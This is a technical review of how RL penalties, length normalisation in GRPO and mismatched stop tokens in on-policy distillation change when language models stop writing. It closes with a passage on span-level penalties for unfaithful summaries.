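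That argument doesn't cover the common practice of starting the value network from a trained reward model. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) describes runs that started this way, with λ = 0.95, and in which answers first became much shorter. These runs show that λ below 1 is not enough to make answers longer. They don't refute the theorem, because they were ordinary runs on long reasoning tasks, not runs with only wrong answers.

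Fatemi and colleagues also trained the same model with GRPO on four unsolvable olympiad problems, and its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Every answer was wrong, so the advantages were all zero and only the KL penalty remained. They suggest that the answers became shorter because this reduced the penalty. But the original model has a KL penalty of zero at any length, so something else must have moved the model away from its starting point first.

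### The dispute over dividing by length

GRPO has no value network and no λ, but its standard loss also divides by answer length. Liu and colleagues argue that this division makes wrong answers longer. Fatemi and colleagues disagree, because a longer answer also has more tokens to penalise. They attribute the longer wrong answers to the penalty on the final stop token.

Suppose two wrong answers, each with an advantage of −1, share their first 99 tokens. One stops at token 100 and the other at token 400. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.0025 in the long one. The weights add up to −1 in both answers, which is Fatemi and colleagues' point, but they affect the choice at token 100 differently. If the model was equally likely to stop or continue there, the short answer lowers the EOS logit by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and the long one raises it by 0.0025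 × 0.5 = 0.00125 (both times the step size). Together, these changes make stopping less likely. Without the division, each token has a weight of −1 in both answers, and the two changes cancel.

The same holds for any pair of lengths. The gradient for a whole answer is the sum of the log-probability gradients of its tokens, so it already accounts for the extra tokens in a longer answer. If we hold the advantages fixed and ignore clipping, dividing the loss by length has the same average effect as dividing the answer's advantage by its length. The short wrong answer then counts as −0.01 and the long one as −0.0025. Training therefore favours the longer of two wrong answers and the shorter of two correct ones, so Liu and colleagues are right about the gradient.

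They also found the division in all five open-source implementations of PPO they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. The T in Fatemi and colleagues' theorem comes from this division.

This point still causes confusion. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) agrees with Liu and colleagues, and adds that removing the division makes the gradient noisier. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, attributes the length bias to giving every token equal weight and recommends averaging within each answer first. In the example above, however, averaging within each answer creates the imbalance, while equal weights make the two pushes cancel.

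Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with GRPO and with their corrected version, Dr. GRPO. Answers got longer under both methods as rewards rose. Under GRPO they kept getting longer after rewards began rising more slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on test problems. The result supports Liu and colleagues' account, but Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Fatemi and colleagues object that removing the length from the denominator makes the loss 1,000 to 30,000 times larger. Liu and colleagues avoid most of this increase in their code by dividing by a fixed number instead.

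### Wrong answers are usually longer

Wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones, but this does not by itself show that penalties lengthen them. Fatemi and colleagues measured average lengths for four models on two mathematics benchmarks and a set of science and engineering questions.

| Model | MATH500, correct / wrong | AIME 2024, correct / wrong | MMLU-STEM, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
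| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 / 11,519 | 7,462 / 14,269 | 1,577 / 3,431 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 / 10,436 | 6,953 / 14,576 | 818 / 1,377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 / 815 | 779 / 989 | 382 / 460 |
| Phi-4 | 529 / 1,107 | 932 / 1,333 | 383 / 406 |

Wrong answers are longer in all twelve comparisons, but each average covers many different questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that harder questions need longer answers and also lead to more mistakes. The gap doesn't seem to come from reinforcement learning alone. In their data, wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3-Base, before that training, were 1.67 times as long as correct ones. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from it, both kinds of answer were about eight times longer, but the ratio was 1.65.

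A change during training in the length gap between wrong and correct answers would be better evidence. *R²PO* (2026) compared an early GRPO checkpoint with a later one on 100 school mathematics questions. Correct answers stayed at 212 tokens, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. The gap widened, as Liu and colleagues predict, but both the change and the sample are small. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tracked the gap throughout training and found that wrong answers were considerably longer than correct ones in Qwen3-1.7B-Base under the standard GRPO loss.

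If every token has equal weight, longer wrong answers should instead make the model write less. Han and colleagues derived the net pressure on length for a group of N answers to the same question:

Nσ(L_correct − L_wrong)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and each L is an average length. For a group of eight answers, two correct with 500 tokens each and six wrong with 1,100 each, the result is about −2,080, and the negative sign means a push towards shorter answers. The formula assumes that every ordinary token competes with EOS, which is unrealistic in the middle of a sentence, so the sign of the result is more reliable than its size. The lengths must also come from answers to the same question, so averages over a whole benchmark, like those in the table, can't be used to work out the direction of the push.

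## Reinforcement-learning experiments that isolate negative updates

Ordinary reinforcement learning updates the model on both right and wrong answers, and either kind of update could lengthen its answers. Researchers can separate the two effects by removing one kind of update and repeating the training. These experiments show that penalizing wrong answers can make a model write more. The extra text raised accuracy mainly on tasks where the model could check its own work.

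### Training on penalties alone

In the number puzzle Countdown, the model has to combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on puzzles of three or four numbers. An answer earned a reward of 0.1 for a properly formatted expression inside answer tags, and another 0.9 if the expression was correct.

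Most of these runs skipped the step in standard GRPO that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the researchers restored this step for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, its answers grew faster and stayed longer.

The division matters most early in training, when the model almost never solves a puzzle and every reward is 0 or 0.1. If only one answer in a group of four has the right format, the average reward is 0.025 and the sample standard deviation is 0.05. Dividing by 0.05 makes every advantage 20 times larger, so the penalty on each badly formatted answer goes from −0.025 to −0.5. Later, when one answer in four solves the puzzle and the other three earn only 0.1, the division roughly doubles the advantages.

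Because the division enlarges rewards as well as penalties, the researchers ran two more versions with it, one with every negative advantage set to zero and the other with every positive advantage set to zero. Answer length followed the run without the division when only positive updates remained, and the run with the division when only negative updates remained. The average reward climbed to 0.1 at the same pace in all the runs, within 25 steps, so differences in how quickly the models learned the format didn't cause the extra length. The researchers concluded that negative updates alone caused the early growth, and they reproduced the division's effect on length with Llama models.

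The proposed mechanism is that the penalties lowered the probability of EOS, which normally follows the closing answer tag. Consistent with this, the models tended to keep writing after that tag, even though the answer was complete. But the paper plots only reward and length, so the fall in EOS probability is an inference. It would have been easy to measure, since the position right after the closing tag is the same in every finished answer.

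The explanation also doesn't fully account for the drop in EOS probability after the closing tag. While all rewards are 0 or 0.1, the penalised answers are the badly formatted ones, and some of those may have no closing tag. The untrained models also tended to write guess after guess until they ran out of tokens, and penalising a cut-off answer should make stopping more likely. The drop could have spread from other positions through shared weights, or it could have come slightly later, once complete but wrong answers were being compared with correct ones.

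The longer answers did not have a consistent effect on accuracy. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on new puzzles was 0.85 without the division and 0.60 with it. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it was 0.84 without the division and 0.86 with it. The paper says the division generally hurts performance, but this is true only of the smaller model. These scores come from full training runs with both kinds of update, so they don't show that the penalties caused the smaller model's lower accuracy.

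A comparison of whole training methods gives a similar result for length. *NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several algorithms. One of them, from Zhu and colleagues, used fixed advantages of −1 for a wrong answer and +0.1 for a correct one. The model trained this way gave the longest answers on test problems, while answers under PPO, GRPO and a GRPO variant called DAPO steadily shrank. Its single-attempt accuracy was 62.1% on the AMC competition problems, against 59.9% for GRPO, but 9.3% on the harder AIME 2025 problems, against 10.0% for GRPO. The fixed penalties also made some runs collapse, with a surge in wrong answers. This comparison is weaker evidence about cause than the Countdown runs because the methods differ in more than the size of their penalties.

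### Removing the penalties

In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) also used Countdown, but studied what the model did with the extra length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and with GRPOMask, a version that keeps the positive updates and sets the negative ones to zero. With negative updates, answers grew longer, contained more attempts to check a result, and became more accurate. Without them, length and the number of attempts levelled off and accuracy fell. The differences were in the same direction on a set of mathematics problems, and doubling the token limit at test time widened the accuracy gap on the hardest of these.

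Setlur and colleagues gave every token equal weight, so the division by answer length that Liu and Fatemi dispute can't explain the difference. With equal weights, penalties on wrong answers cancel out at a possible stopping point if stopping and continuing fail equally often. In Countdown, stopping after a wrong expression fails more often than continuing, because a model that stops there always fails, while one that tries again may succeed.

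Suppose 100 answers have just finished a wrong attempt, the stopping probability is 0.5, and a fifth of the answers that continue eventually succeed. The 50 that stop each lower the EOS logit by 0.5 units. Of the 50 that continue, 40 fail, and each of those raises it by 0.5 units. Overall, the logit falls by 5 units, so the model becomes more likely to try again.

The ten successes also lower the EOS logit, because they reward the decision to continue. Positive updates alone could therefore lengthen answers too, so the arithmetic doesn't explain why growth levelled off without negative updates. A collapse in entropy may explain it. Setlur and colleagues found that, without negative updates, the model's entropy collapsed, meaning that it put nearly all its probability on a few next tokens. It tried fewer distinct expressions in Countdown, and more of its answers to the mathematics problems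 ended in a repeating stream of tokens.

They also proved, for a simplified model, that a small penalty on the most likely action raises entropy when that action is wrong. This fits the softmax derivation, in which penalizing a likely token spreads probability out and penalizing an unlikely one concentrates it.

According to Setlur and colleagues, when EOS loses probability, that probability goes to words such as "Wait", which start another round of checking. For the language models, however, they report answer length and the number of checks, not the probability of EOS.

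### A toy model with a visible stopping probability

Setlur and colleagues plotted the stopping probability in a much simpler system, which they call the p^k model. At each step, it chooses one of 100 ordinary actions or "stop", based only on the previous action. Choosing the one correct ordinary action ends the attempt with a reward of 1. Stopping first, or taking 100 steps without finding the correct action, earns nothing. At the start of training, "stop" is about 3,000 times as likely as the correct action.

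Under GRPO, the probability of "stop" fell and the average attempt grew from 15 steps to 45. If that probability were the same at every step, these lengths would correspond to a fall from about 7% to 2%. The longer attempts found the correct action often enough for positive updates to outweigh the negative ones and quickly raise that action's probability, and attempts became short again. When Setlur and colleagues removed the negative updates, neither length nor reward improved, and the probability of "stop" barely changed.

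This is a direct measurement of negative updates making a model stop later. But part of the delay may arise because the toy model, unlike the language-model runs, averages the loss over the steps of each attempt, which by itself favours longer failures.

The language models did not go through the second phase, in which attempts became short again. Setlur and colleagues suggest that a language model has much more trouble finding a shortcut to the right answer.

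### Why checking matters

The name p^k refers to the probability that k independent guesses are all wrong, where p is the probability that each one is wrong. With p = 0.9, a single guess succeeds 10% of the time. A model that can check its guesses and stops at the first correct one succeeds 65% of the time with up to ten guesses, and 88% with up to twenty. A model that can't check them has to pick one at random, so it succeeds 10% of the time however many it makes, and can improve only by making better guesses.

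Countdown is close to the first case. Finding the right expression may take a long search, but checking one takes only a few arithmetic steps. Multiplying two five-digit numbers is closer to the second, because checking the product takes about as much work as computing it. When Setlur and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on this kind of multiplication with a limit of 4,096 tokens, negative updates had little effect on the number of checks or on accuracy.

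They then fine-tuned the same model on multiplications worked out by stronger models, with checks of the intermediate steps, and repeated the comparison. This time, the model trained with negative updates made more checks and became much more accurate, while checks stayed rare in the model trained without them. When allowed 16 times as many tokens at test time, the model without the extra fine-tuning gained at most 2% in accuracy, while the fine-tuned model kept improving as the limit rose.

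The worked examples probably taught the model other habits besides checking, so comparing the original model with the fine-tuned one doesn't isolate the effect of checking. Comparing the fine-tuned model with and without negative updates is cleaner, because nothing else differed. The results suggest that penalties mostly amplify a habit the model already has. A lower stopping probability leaves room for another check, but the model has to be able to carry it out.

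### When a short limit reverses the effect

Penalties can also make a model stop sooner. Setlur and colleagues trained models on easy mathematics problems with limits of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The shortest limit cut off answers that might have succeeded with more space, and these were counted as wrong. The model trained at that limit tended to stop early with a wrong answer. It scored best of the three when tested at 4,000 tokens, but gained nothing when the test limit rose from 8,000 to 32,000. The model trained at 8,000 tokens made the best use of extra space.

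This agrees with the theory, in which penalties on cut-off answers favour stopping on average. Penalising every wrong answer can therefore raise or lower the stopping probability, depending on how many wrong answers the limit cuts off. Setlur and colleagues did not measure EOS probability in these runs, so the evidence is again the behaviour of the trained models.

### Runaway length without penalties

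Answers can also grow too long when nearly every token receives a reward, as in the first version of Self-Rewarding PPO. Zhang and colleagues found that its answers became unnaturally long and their quality fell.

The way PPO assigns credit could explain this. Zhang and colleagues used λ = 0.95, so a token also gets credit for later rewards, reduced by 5% for each token of distance. Suppose that every token receives a reward of 0.05 and the value network still predicts zero. A token in the middle of a long answer then gets credit of about 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1. EOS has no later tokens, so it gets only its own 0.05. Continuing at that point therefore gets about 20 times as much credit as stopping.

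Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem by moving the whole reward to the EOS token. In the example, a 200-token answer then receives a reward of 10 at EOS, and a token 100 places earlier gets credit of only 10 × 0.95^100, or about 0.06. Stopping therefore gets far more credit than continuing. A well-trained value network would reduce both differences, and the exact numbers depend on the assumed rewards. They observed the change in length but did not observe the probability of EOS.

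Responses probably grew longer in the Countdown runs because penalties made EOS less likely, whereas here they grew longer because rewards made every other token more likely. Growth in length during training is therefore not enough to show that penalties are responsible.

### An exit gate as an analogy

*Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026) tracked a stopping decision directly, but in a different kind of model. Its looped models pass each token through the same layers up to four times, and a component called an exit gate gives the probability of finishing after each pass. The gate controls how much computation a token receives, not where the answer ends.

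In one reinforcement-learning run, the training signal could change the gate, and the probability of exiting at the fourth pass fell from 0.29 to 0.03. In another, Marchenko and colleagues stopped the signal from changing the gate, and the probability stayed between 0.28 and 0.31 for all 140 steps. They point out that the sampled tokens had higher probabilities on later passes. For a penalised answer, training could therefore reduce the loss by shifting weight to earlier passes, without changing the text.

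The two runs also differed in token limit, learning-rate schedule and several other settings, so the comparison doesn't prove that blocking the signal kept the gate stable. Still, it suggests that a penalty meant for an answer's content can also change a separate decision about when to stop, and the same risk may apply to EOS.

### From puzzles to factual writing

Countdown grades only the final expression, so wrong attempts along the way don't lower the score, but every false date in a biography is an error. Suppose a model guesses a composer's birth year ten times, and each guess has a 10% chance of being right. As in the puzzle, there is a 65% chance that the right year appears at least once, but the text will also contain nine wrong years on average. A lower stopping probability could therefore help in Countdown but harm factual writing.

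Checking facts also differs from checking arithmetic. A model can redo a sum, but rereading its answer won't supply a composer's birth year that it never learned. A model can still detect some false claims, such as a birth year later than the composer's first published work. But for most obscure facts, the task is probably closer to multiplication than to Countdown, and extra text would help little. This is a prediction, since none of these experiments scored the truth of long factual answers.

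Another difference is that the Countdown and *e3* experiments penalised whole answers, including the EOS token whenever there was one, while a penalty on a false date leaves EOS out. The most direct explanation for the longer Countdown answers therefore doesn't apply to that penalty. It could still affect stopping indirectly, but a puzzle experiment can't show the size or direction of that effect, or whether a much larger model would respond as these did. Most of the models tested had between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

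The method of these experiments is easier to apply to token-level penalties than their results are. Researchers could train one model with penalties on false spans and another with those penalties set to zero, then record the EOS probability at the same sentence ends in both. They would also need to count the true and false claims that follow, because a longer biography could contain more of either.

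## Distillation experiments in which the stop token itself was penalised

In most of the experiments so far, researchers inferred a change in stopping probability from answer length. On-policy distillation allows a more direct test, because the teacher gives the student's stop token its own score. In *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, Yang and colleagues recorded the student's stopping probability while the teacher's scores penalised its stop token. The probability fell to nearly zero, and many answers ran to the token limit. This is strong evidence about penalties that cover the stop token, but weaker evidence about penalties on false spans.

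### How the teacher comes to penalise stopping

The experiments penalised the stop token by accident. Base and chat models often use different stop tokens, so when developers distil a chat model into a base model, the two may end an answer at the same point but with different tokens.

As before, each token that the student samples receives the signal

A_t = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

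Suppose the student has finished an answer and gives its own stop token a probability of 0.80. The teacher gives that token 0.001 and another stop token 0.95. If the student stops, the signal is log 0.001 − log 0.80, or about −6.7. This is a heavy penalty, even though the teacher is more likely to stop here than the student is. If the two stop tokens were treated as one action, the student's total would be 0.80 and the teacher's 0.951. The signal would then be about +0.17, a mild push towards stopping.

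Suppose the remaining probability, 0.20 for the student and 0.049 for the teacher, belongs to tokens that continue the text. Continuing then has a signal of about −1.4, compared with −6.7 for stopping, so training shifts probability from stopping to continuing. If the student never samples the teacher's stop token, training can only match the teacher's ratio between the student's stop token and continuing, which is 0.001 to 0.049. The student's stopping probability would settle at 0.02. With that probability at every sentence end, the student would write on average about 49 more sentences after finishing the answer, compared with 0.25 before training.

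### The Qwen3 run

Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and Qwen3-4B, with thinking switched off, as the teacher. They trained on mathematics problems for 200 steps, with 64 student answers per step and a limit of 7,168 tokens per answer. At the last position of each answer, they recorded the probability each model gave to each stop token.

Early in training, the student gave its own stop token a probability of about 0.8. This fell to near zero as answers grew longer and the truncation rate rose. The teacher's stop token did not replace it, because a token receives a signal of its own only when the student samples it, and the student gave this one a probability of only about 10^-11. The whole run contained at most 92 million sampled tokens, so at that probability the chance of the student sampling it even once was below 0.1%.

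Yang and colleagues argue that scoring the whole vocabulary at each position, instead of only the sampled token, might not help much. In the example, the signal for the teacher's stop token would be about +25, but this kind of distillation minimises reverse KL, which weights that signal by the student's probability for the token, 10^-11. They did not test this argument because scoring the whole vocabulary takes much more compute.

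The fall from 0.8 to near zero probably overstates the change at any one sentence end. When an answer ends naturally, its last position is where the student chose to stop, so the stopping probability there is usually high. A truncated answer can end anywhere, even in the middle of a word. As more answers hit the limit, the average would therefore fall even if the model did not change. The model clearly did change, since the same limit cut off many more answers later in training. Scoring the same finished answers at every checkpoint would avoid the problem with the average.

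### Four fixes

To test whether the mismatch caused the problem, Yang and colleagues repeated the Qwen3 run with four fixes. The table shows how each would affect the example above.

| Fix | What it changes | Signal when the student stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Longer stop list | The decoding software ends the answer at either stop token | −6.7 | Almost the same as with no fix |
| 2. Teacher mapping | The teacher's probability for every stop token moves to the student's own stop token | +0.17 | Length and truncation much closer to the teacher's |
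| 3. Shared stop action | Each model's stop tokens count as one action, with their probabilities added | +0.17 | Similar to fix 2 |
| 4. Single stop token | As fix 2, and the student can no longer sample any other stop token | +0.17 | Similar to fix 2 |

The longer stop list failed because it only had an effect when the student produced the teacher's stop token, which it almost never did. The teacher's scores still penalised the one the student used. The other three fixes changed those scores, and the student's probability of stopping no longer collapsed. Since these fixes left the problems, the models and the rest of the training method unchanged, this is good evidence that the penalty on the stop token caused most of the extra length in this run.

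Others had found the mismatch earlier. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, listed mismatched special tokens, including stop tokens, among the reasons that distillation fails. When they masked these tokens, removing the signal on them, a Qwen2.5-7B student's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 36.4 to 40.7. More than three-quarters of that gain came from solving eight problems instead of three on one 30-problem competition, so its size is uncertain. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Region Behavior Blending for On-Policy Distillation*, mapped the two Qwen3 stop tokens to a single event, much like fix 3. This was a routine step in an experiment on another question, and they did not compare it with leaving the mismatch in place.

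### Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3

Yang and colleagues then tested fix 3 on Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, in each case with the base version as the student and the chat version as the teacher. In Llama-3.2-3B, as in Qwen3, the chat version lists stop tokens that the base version does not. The two versions of Gemma-3-4B list the same stop tokens but tend to end their output with different ones, so comparing the lists would not reveal the mismatch.

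Without the fix, the total stopping probability fell to near zero in both students. The fix made answers much shorter, and fewer hit the limit, though recovery was slower than in Qwen3. Gemma's answers were fairly close to the teacher's in length, while Llama's remained noticeably longer. The Gemma student also kept using its own stop token, so it could learn when to stop without copying the teacher's stop token.

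### Why answers still grew early in training

Even with fix 3, answers in all three model families grew longer before they got shorter. The growth was slight in Qwen3 and larger in Llama and Gemma. Yang and colleagues suggest that part of this growth comes from how distillation assigns credit.

For a whole answer, reverse KL is the average, over the student's own answers, of the log of the student's probability minus the log of the teacher's. Stopping adds nothing further to this sum, while continuing adds some expected disagreement with the teacher at every later position. An update that accounted for the whole answer would count this future disagreement against the decision to continue. The usual token-by-token update leaves it out, so it penalises continuing too little.

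For a fixed text so far, they prove that the push missing from the stop logit is

h × C

where h is the stopping probability and C is the average future disagreement, counted as zero when the student stops. If h is 0.20 and continuing leads to an expected disagreement of 3, then C is 0.80 × 3 = 2.4 and the missing push is 0.48. It can never be negative. This doesn't mean that training always makes stopping less likely, because the teacher's signal at that position may still favour it. The result says only that the push towards stopping is weaker than it would be if the update covered the whole answer.

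The missing push shrinks as the student becomes more like the teacher, which would be consistent with answers getting longer at first and then shorter. But Yang and colleagues did not measure C or train with the missing term restored, so this explanation remains a plausible prediction.

Restoring the term could make updates noisier, especially for long answers. Fu and colleagues derived worst-case bounds on this noise. When answers double in length, the bound grows fourfold for token-by-token updates and sixteenfold for updates that include future disagreement. In a small simulated task, giving future terms more weight also made training noisier and less stable.

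### The late collapse in K2-Horizon

K2-Horizon is a 7-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from several stages of its training. Yang and colleagues used the final model as the teacher and three earlier checkpoints as students. The earliest student, taken after pretraining, mostly used a different stop token from the teacher's, but sometimes sampled the teacher's token too. This student could therefore receive a direct training signal on the teacher's token, and ordinary distillation taught it to use that token.

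Later in the same run, the probabilities of both stop tokens fell towards zero, and eventually almost every answer reached the limit. The same happened more gradually with fix 3. The mismatch can't explain this second collapse, because in the first run the student had already learned the teacher's stop token, and with fix 3 the choice of stop token didn't affect the signal.

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues suggest that the missing future term may contribute, but they do not settle on a cause. Their derivation implies that the term's effect should be small once the student resembles the teacher. The explanation would therefore work only if the two models still differed greatly over what came next, or had become different again.

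Students that started from the two later checkpoints already favoured the teacher's stop token. They did not collapse, and fix 3 made little difference to them. However, these runs lasted 200 steps, while the run from the pretrained checkpoint lasted 400, so the students might have collapsed with longer training.

### When the teacher really does write more

A teacher can also penalise a student for stopping where the teacher would have continued. *SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher, SU-01, that can reason about a hard mathematics problem for more than 100,000 tokens. The students had a limit of 32,000 tokens or less. Under ordinary distillation, the answers of one student, Intern-S2-Preview, became much longer and more repetitive, and many hit the limit.

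He and colleagues first masked the signal on the token that ends the thinking and the one that ends the reply. This helped for a while, but the truncation rate still climbed sharply late in training. They then tried a KL penalty for moving away from the student's original behaviour, which brought the truncation rate close to zero. The student scored 21.7 on a set of proof problems before distillation, 38.1 with masking, 38.5 with the KL penalty and 44.5 with both.

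Masking was probably not enough because the signal on continuing also lowers the stopping probability. Suppose the student stops with probability 0.50 and the teacher with probability 0.10. The formula for the signal gives −1.6 for stopping and +0.6 for continuing, which together lower the stop logit by 0.55 times the step size. Masking removes the signal on stopping, but the signal on continuing still lowers the stop logit by 0.15 times the step size. The stopping probability therefore falls more slowly, but still towards the teacher's 0.10.

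Masking works much better in the earlier example, where the teacher stops with a different token. Continuing has a signal of −1.4 there, so when the signal on stopping is masked, training raises the stopping probability towards the teacher's total of 0.951. Masking can therefore repair a mismatch between stop tokens, but it can only delay the effect of a teacher that writes longer answers. He and colleagues did not report stopping probabilities, so this is a prediction, though it fits their truncation curves.

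### Rival explanations for long answers

Three other papers from 2026 give different explanations for failures in on-policy distillation. Yang and colleagues regard these as compatible with their own explanation, because in each case the student must first fail to stop. But any answer that reaches the length limit has failed to stop, so this doesn't show that a penalty on stopping came first.

Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, attribute the rise in truncated answers to repetition. In three pairs of Qwen2.5-Math students and stronger teachers, training went well at first. Then, within about 30 steps, the truncation rate rose towards 100%, and the share of long answers ending in highly repetitive text rose from near zero to between 30% and 60%. After this, repetitive tokens made up about 30% of all tokens, and their average signal was four to nine times that of other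 tokens. They describe a feedback loop in which the teacher also assigns high probability to repeated text, so the signal rewards repetition and the student repeats itself more.

The size of the signal overstates its effect on the model. For a sampled token with probability p, the gradient on its logit is the signal times 1 − p. If the student gives a repeated word a probability of 0.90 and the teacher gives it 0.99, the signal is about +0.10 but the gradient is only about 0.01. The loop could still matter because there are so many repeated tokens.

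Their remedy, which added a KL penalty and mixed complete worked solutions into the training data, does not settle the cause either. In one comparison, the KL penalty alone raised average accuracy from 28.0% to 29.7%, and adding the solutions raised it to 35.7%. The solutions gave the student examples of both writing without repetition and ending an answer.

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, instead point to the quality of the teacher's signal, which gets worse as the student's answer gets longer. They cut long student answers at different points and let either the student or the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when the cut came after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher when it came after 16,000. Training worked best with limits of 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and became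 unstable late in the runs with limits of 10,000 or 15,000. With the 15,000-token limit, the student first became uncertain at the ends of its answers, and the uncertainty then spread towards the beginning. In these runs, the teacher was a further-trained version of the student, so the two probably used the same stop token, which makes a stop-token mismatch an unlikely cause.

In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) attribute the long answers to reverse KL itself, which made the student concentrate nearly all its probability on a few next tokens. They compared it with forward KL, which averages over the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's. After training on answers of up to 4,096 tokens with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, the reverse-KL student averaged 8,166 tokens on school mathematics problems, close to the test limit of 8,192, while the forward-KL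 student averaged 582. Their accuracies were almost the same, at 69.8% and 68.9% respectively.

A mismatch between stop tokens could produce the same contrast. Under forward KL, the push on a token's logit is the teacher's probability minus the student's. In the first example, the teacher's stop token would get a push of about 0.95 under forward KL, even though the student almost never samples it, and almost none under reverse KL. It is unclear whether the models were mismatched, because Zhao and colleagues used a base model as the student but name the chat versions of Qwen3 as the teachers in their main text and the base versions in their appendix. Repeating the comparison with fix 3 would show how much of the difference comes from reverse KL alone.

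In another case, long answers appeared when the teacher had too little influence. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) combined distillation with a reward for the correct final answer. In one run with Llama-3.2-1B, the reward's part of the update was about 10,000 times as large as the teacher's. Answers grew steadily longer, with repeated checks, which the teacher's signal penalised but the reward did not. A token-level penalty can therefore also keep answers short, depending on which tokens it makes less likely.

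### Longer answers, similar accuracy

Extra text did not always make the final answer wrong. In the Qwen3 run, distillation could still improve the student's accuracy while its answers ran to the limit. One sample answer contained the correct result after 1,094 tokens, then repeated a "Final Answer" block 704 times. Another reached the correct result after 759 tokens, tried to check it with badly chosen numbers, stated that they did not work, and repeated the same attempt 371 times. Yang and colleagues chose these answers as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such loops were.

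Measured accuracy also depended on how the grader found the answer. One grader took the last boxed result in the text. Another read only the last 300 characters, so it was more likely to miss a correct answer followed by a long repetition. The teacher's score with the second grader rose from 6.3% to 24.3% after Yang and colleagues corrected how it handled the formatting of Qwen3's answers. Fixing the mismatch changed accuracy only modestly and inconsistently for Gemma, Llama and K2-Horizon, and Llama scored close to zero either way. By contrast, in the runs Luo and colleagues studied, accuracy fell sharply when answers became long and repetitive.

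All runs in *When EOS Tokens Disagree* used single-turn mathematics problems, where every stop token has the same function and only the final result counts. In a system that uses tools, stop tokens can have different functions, so treating them as one action, as fix 3 does, could teach a model to end its turn when it should wait for a tool.

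## Training experiments that penalise false statements

The most direct way to test whether penalising false statements changes when a model stops writing is to mark the false words in its answers, penalise only those words, and record where its answers end after training. One study of summaries penalised false words this way but reported neither length nor stopping probability. Most other experiments score a whole answer by how much of it is true. Answers became shorter in some of these experiments and longer in others, depending on what else the reward measured.

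### False words in summaries

In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained models to summarise texts without adding or distorting facts. Four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters first wrote summaries of news articles and chat dialogues. GPT-4o then compared each summary with its source and listed the exact words that the source did not support. Its instructions included an example of a news summary that gives 76 deaths when the article gives 67, where the correct label is only the number.

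This produced 64,219 summaries with no marked words and 47,678 with at least one. In the unfaithful summaries, the share of marked tokens ranged from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B on one of the news datasets to 43% for Llama-3.2-1B on the dialogues.

Write p(x) for the probability the model gives to a token, and ε for the weight on unfaithful summaries. With gradient ascent, the loss is

−(1 − ε) Σ log p(x), over all tokens of a faithful summary

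+ε Σ log p(x), over only the marked tokens of an unfaithful summary

Unlikelihood training keeps the first line and replaces the second with −ε Σ log(1 − p(x)). Under both losses, the unmarked words of an unfaithful summary do not affect training.

The third method, task-vector negation, works on the network's weights. It fine-tunes one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones, then subtracts the original weights from each copy to get two "task vectors". The final model is

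original weights + (1 − ε) × faithful vector − ε × unfaithful vector

The baseline model learned only from the faithful summaries. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of how consistent the dialogue summaries were with their sources, on a scale up to 5.

| Model | Baseline | Gradient ascent (ε = 0.01) | Unlikelihood (ε = 0.5) | Task-vector negation (ε = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.035 | 4.094 | 4.166 | 4.010 |
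| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4.170 | 4.176 | 4.342 | 4.231 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4.528 | 4.546 | 4.675 | 4.733 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.581 | 4.641 | 4.749 | 4.760 |

Unlikelihood training beat the baseline for every model on all three datasets. Gradient ascent usually beat the baseline only slightly, and task-vector negation made the smallest model worse on all three. GPT-4o also labelled the training data, so part of the gain could reflect how it classifies errors. Unlikelihood training also scored better than the baseline on AlignScore, a separate automatic measure.

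Gradient ascent helped only at the very low weight of 0.01. Higher weights eventually destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text, while unlikelihood training still helped at 0.7. The losses explain this well, because gradient ascent pushes a false word's logit down harder as the word becomes less likely, and unlikelihood training pushes it down less. At the weights in the table, when a false word has a probability of 0.60, its logit falls by 0.004 times the step size under gradient ascent and 0.30 times the step size under unlikelihood training. When the probability has fallen to 0.01, which is also when squeezing is worst, the multipliers are 0.010 and 0.005.

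### What the summaries reveal about stopping

Neither span penalty applies to the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. The ordinary training loss covers every token of the faithful summaries, which under standard practice includes the final EOS, so the models had 64,219 examples of where to end a summary. The baseline learned from the same faithful summaries, so any difference in length between it and the penalised models would come mainly from the penalty.

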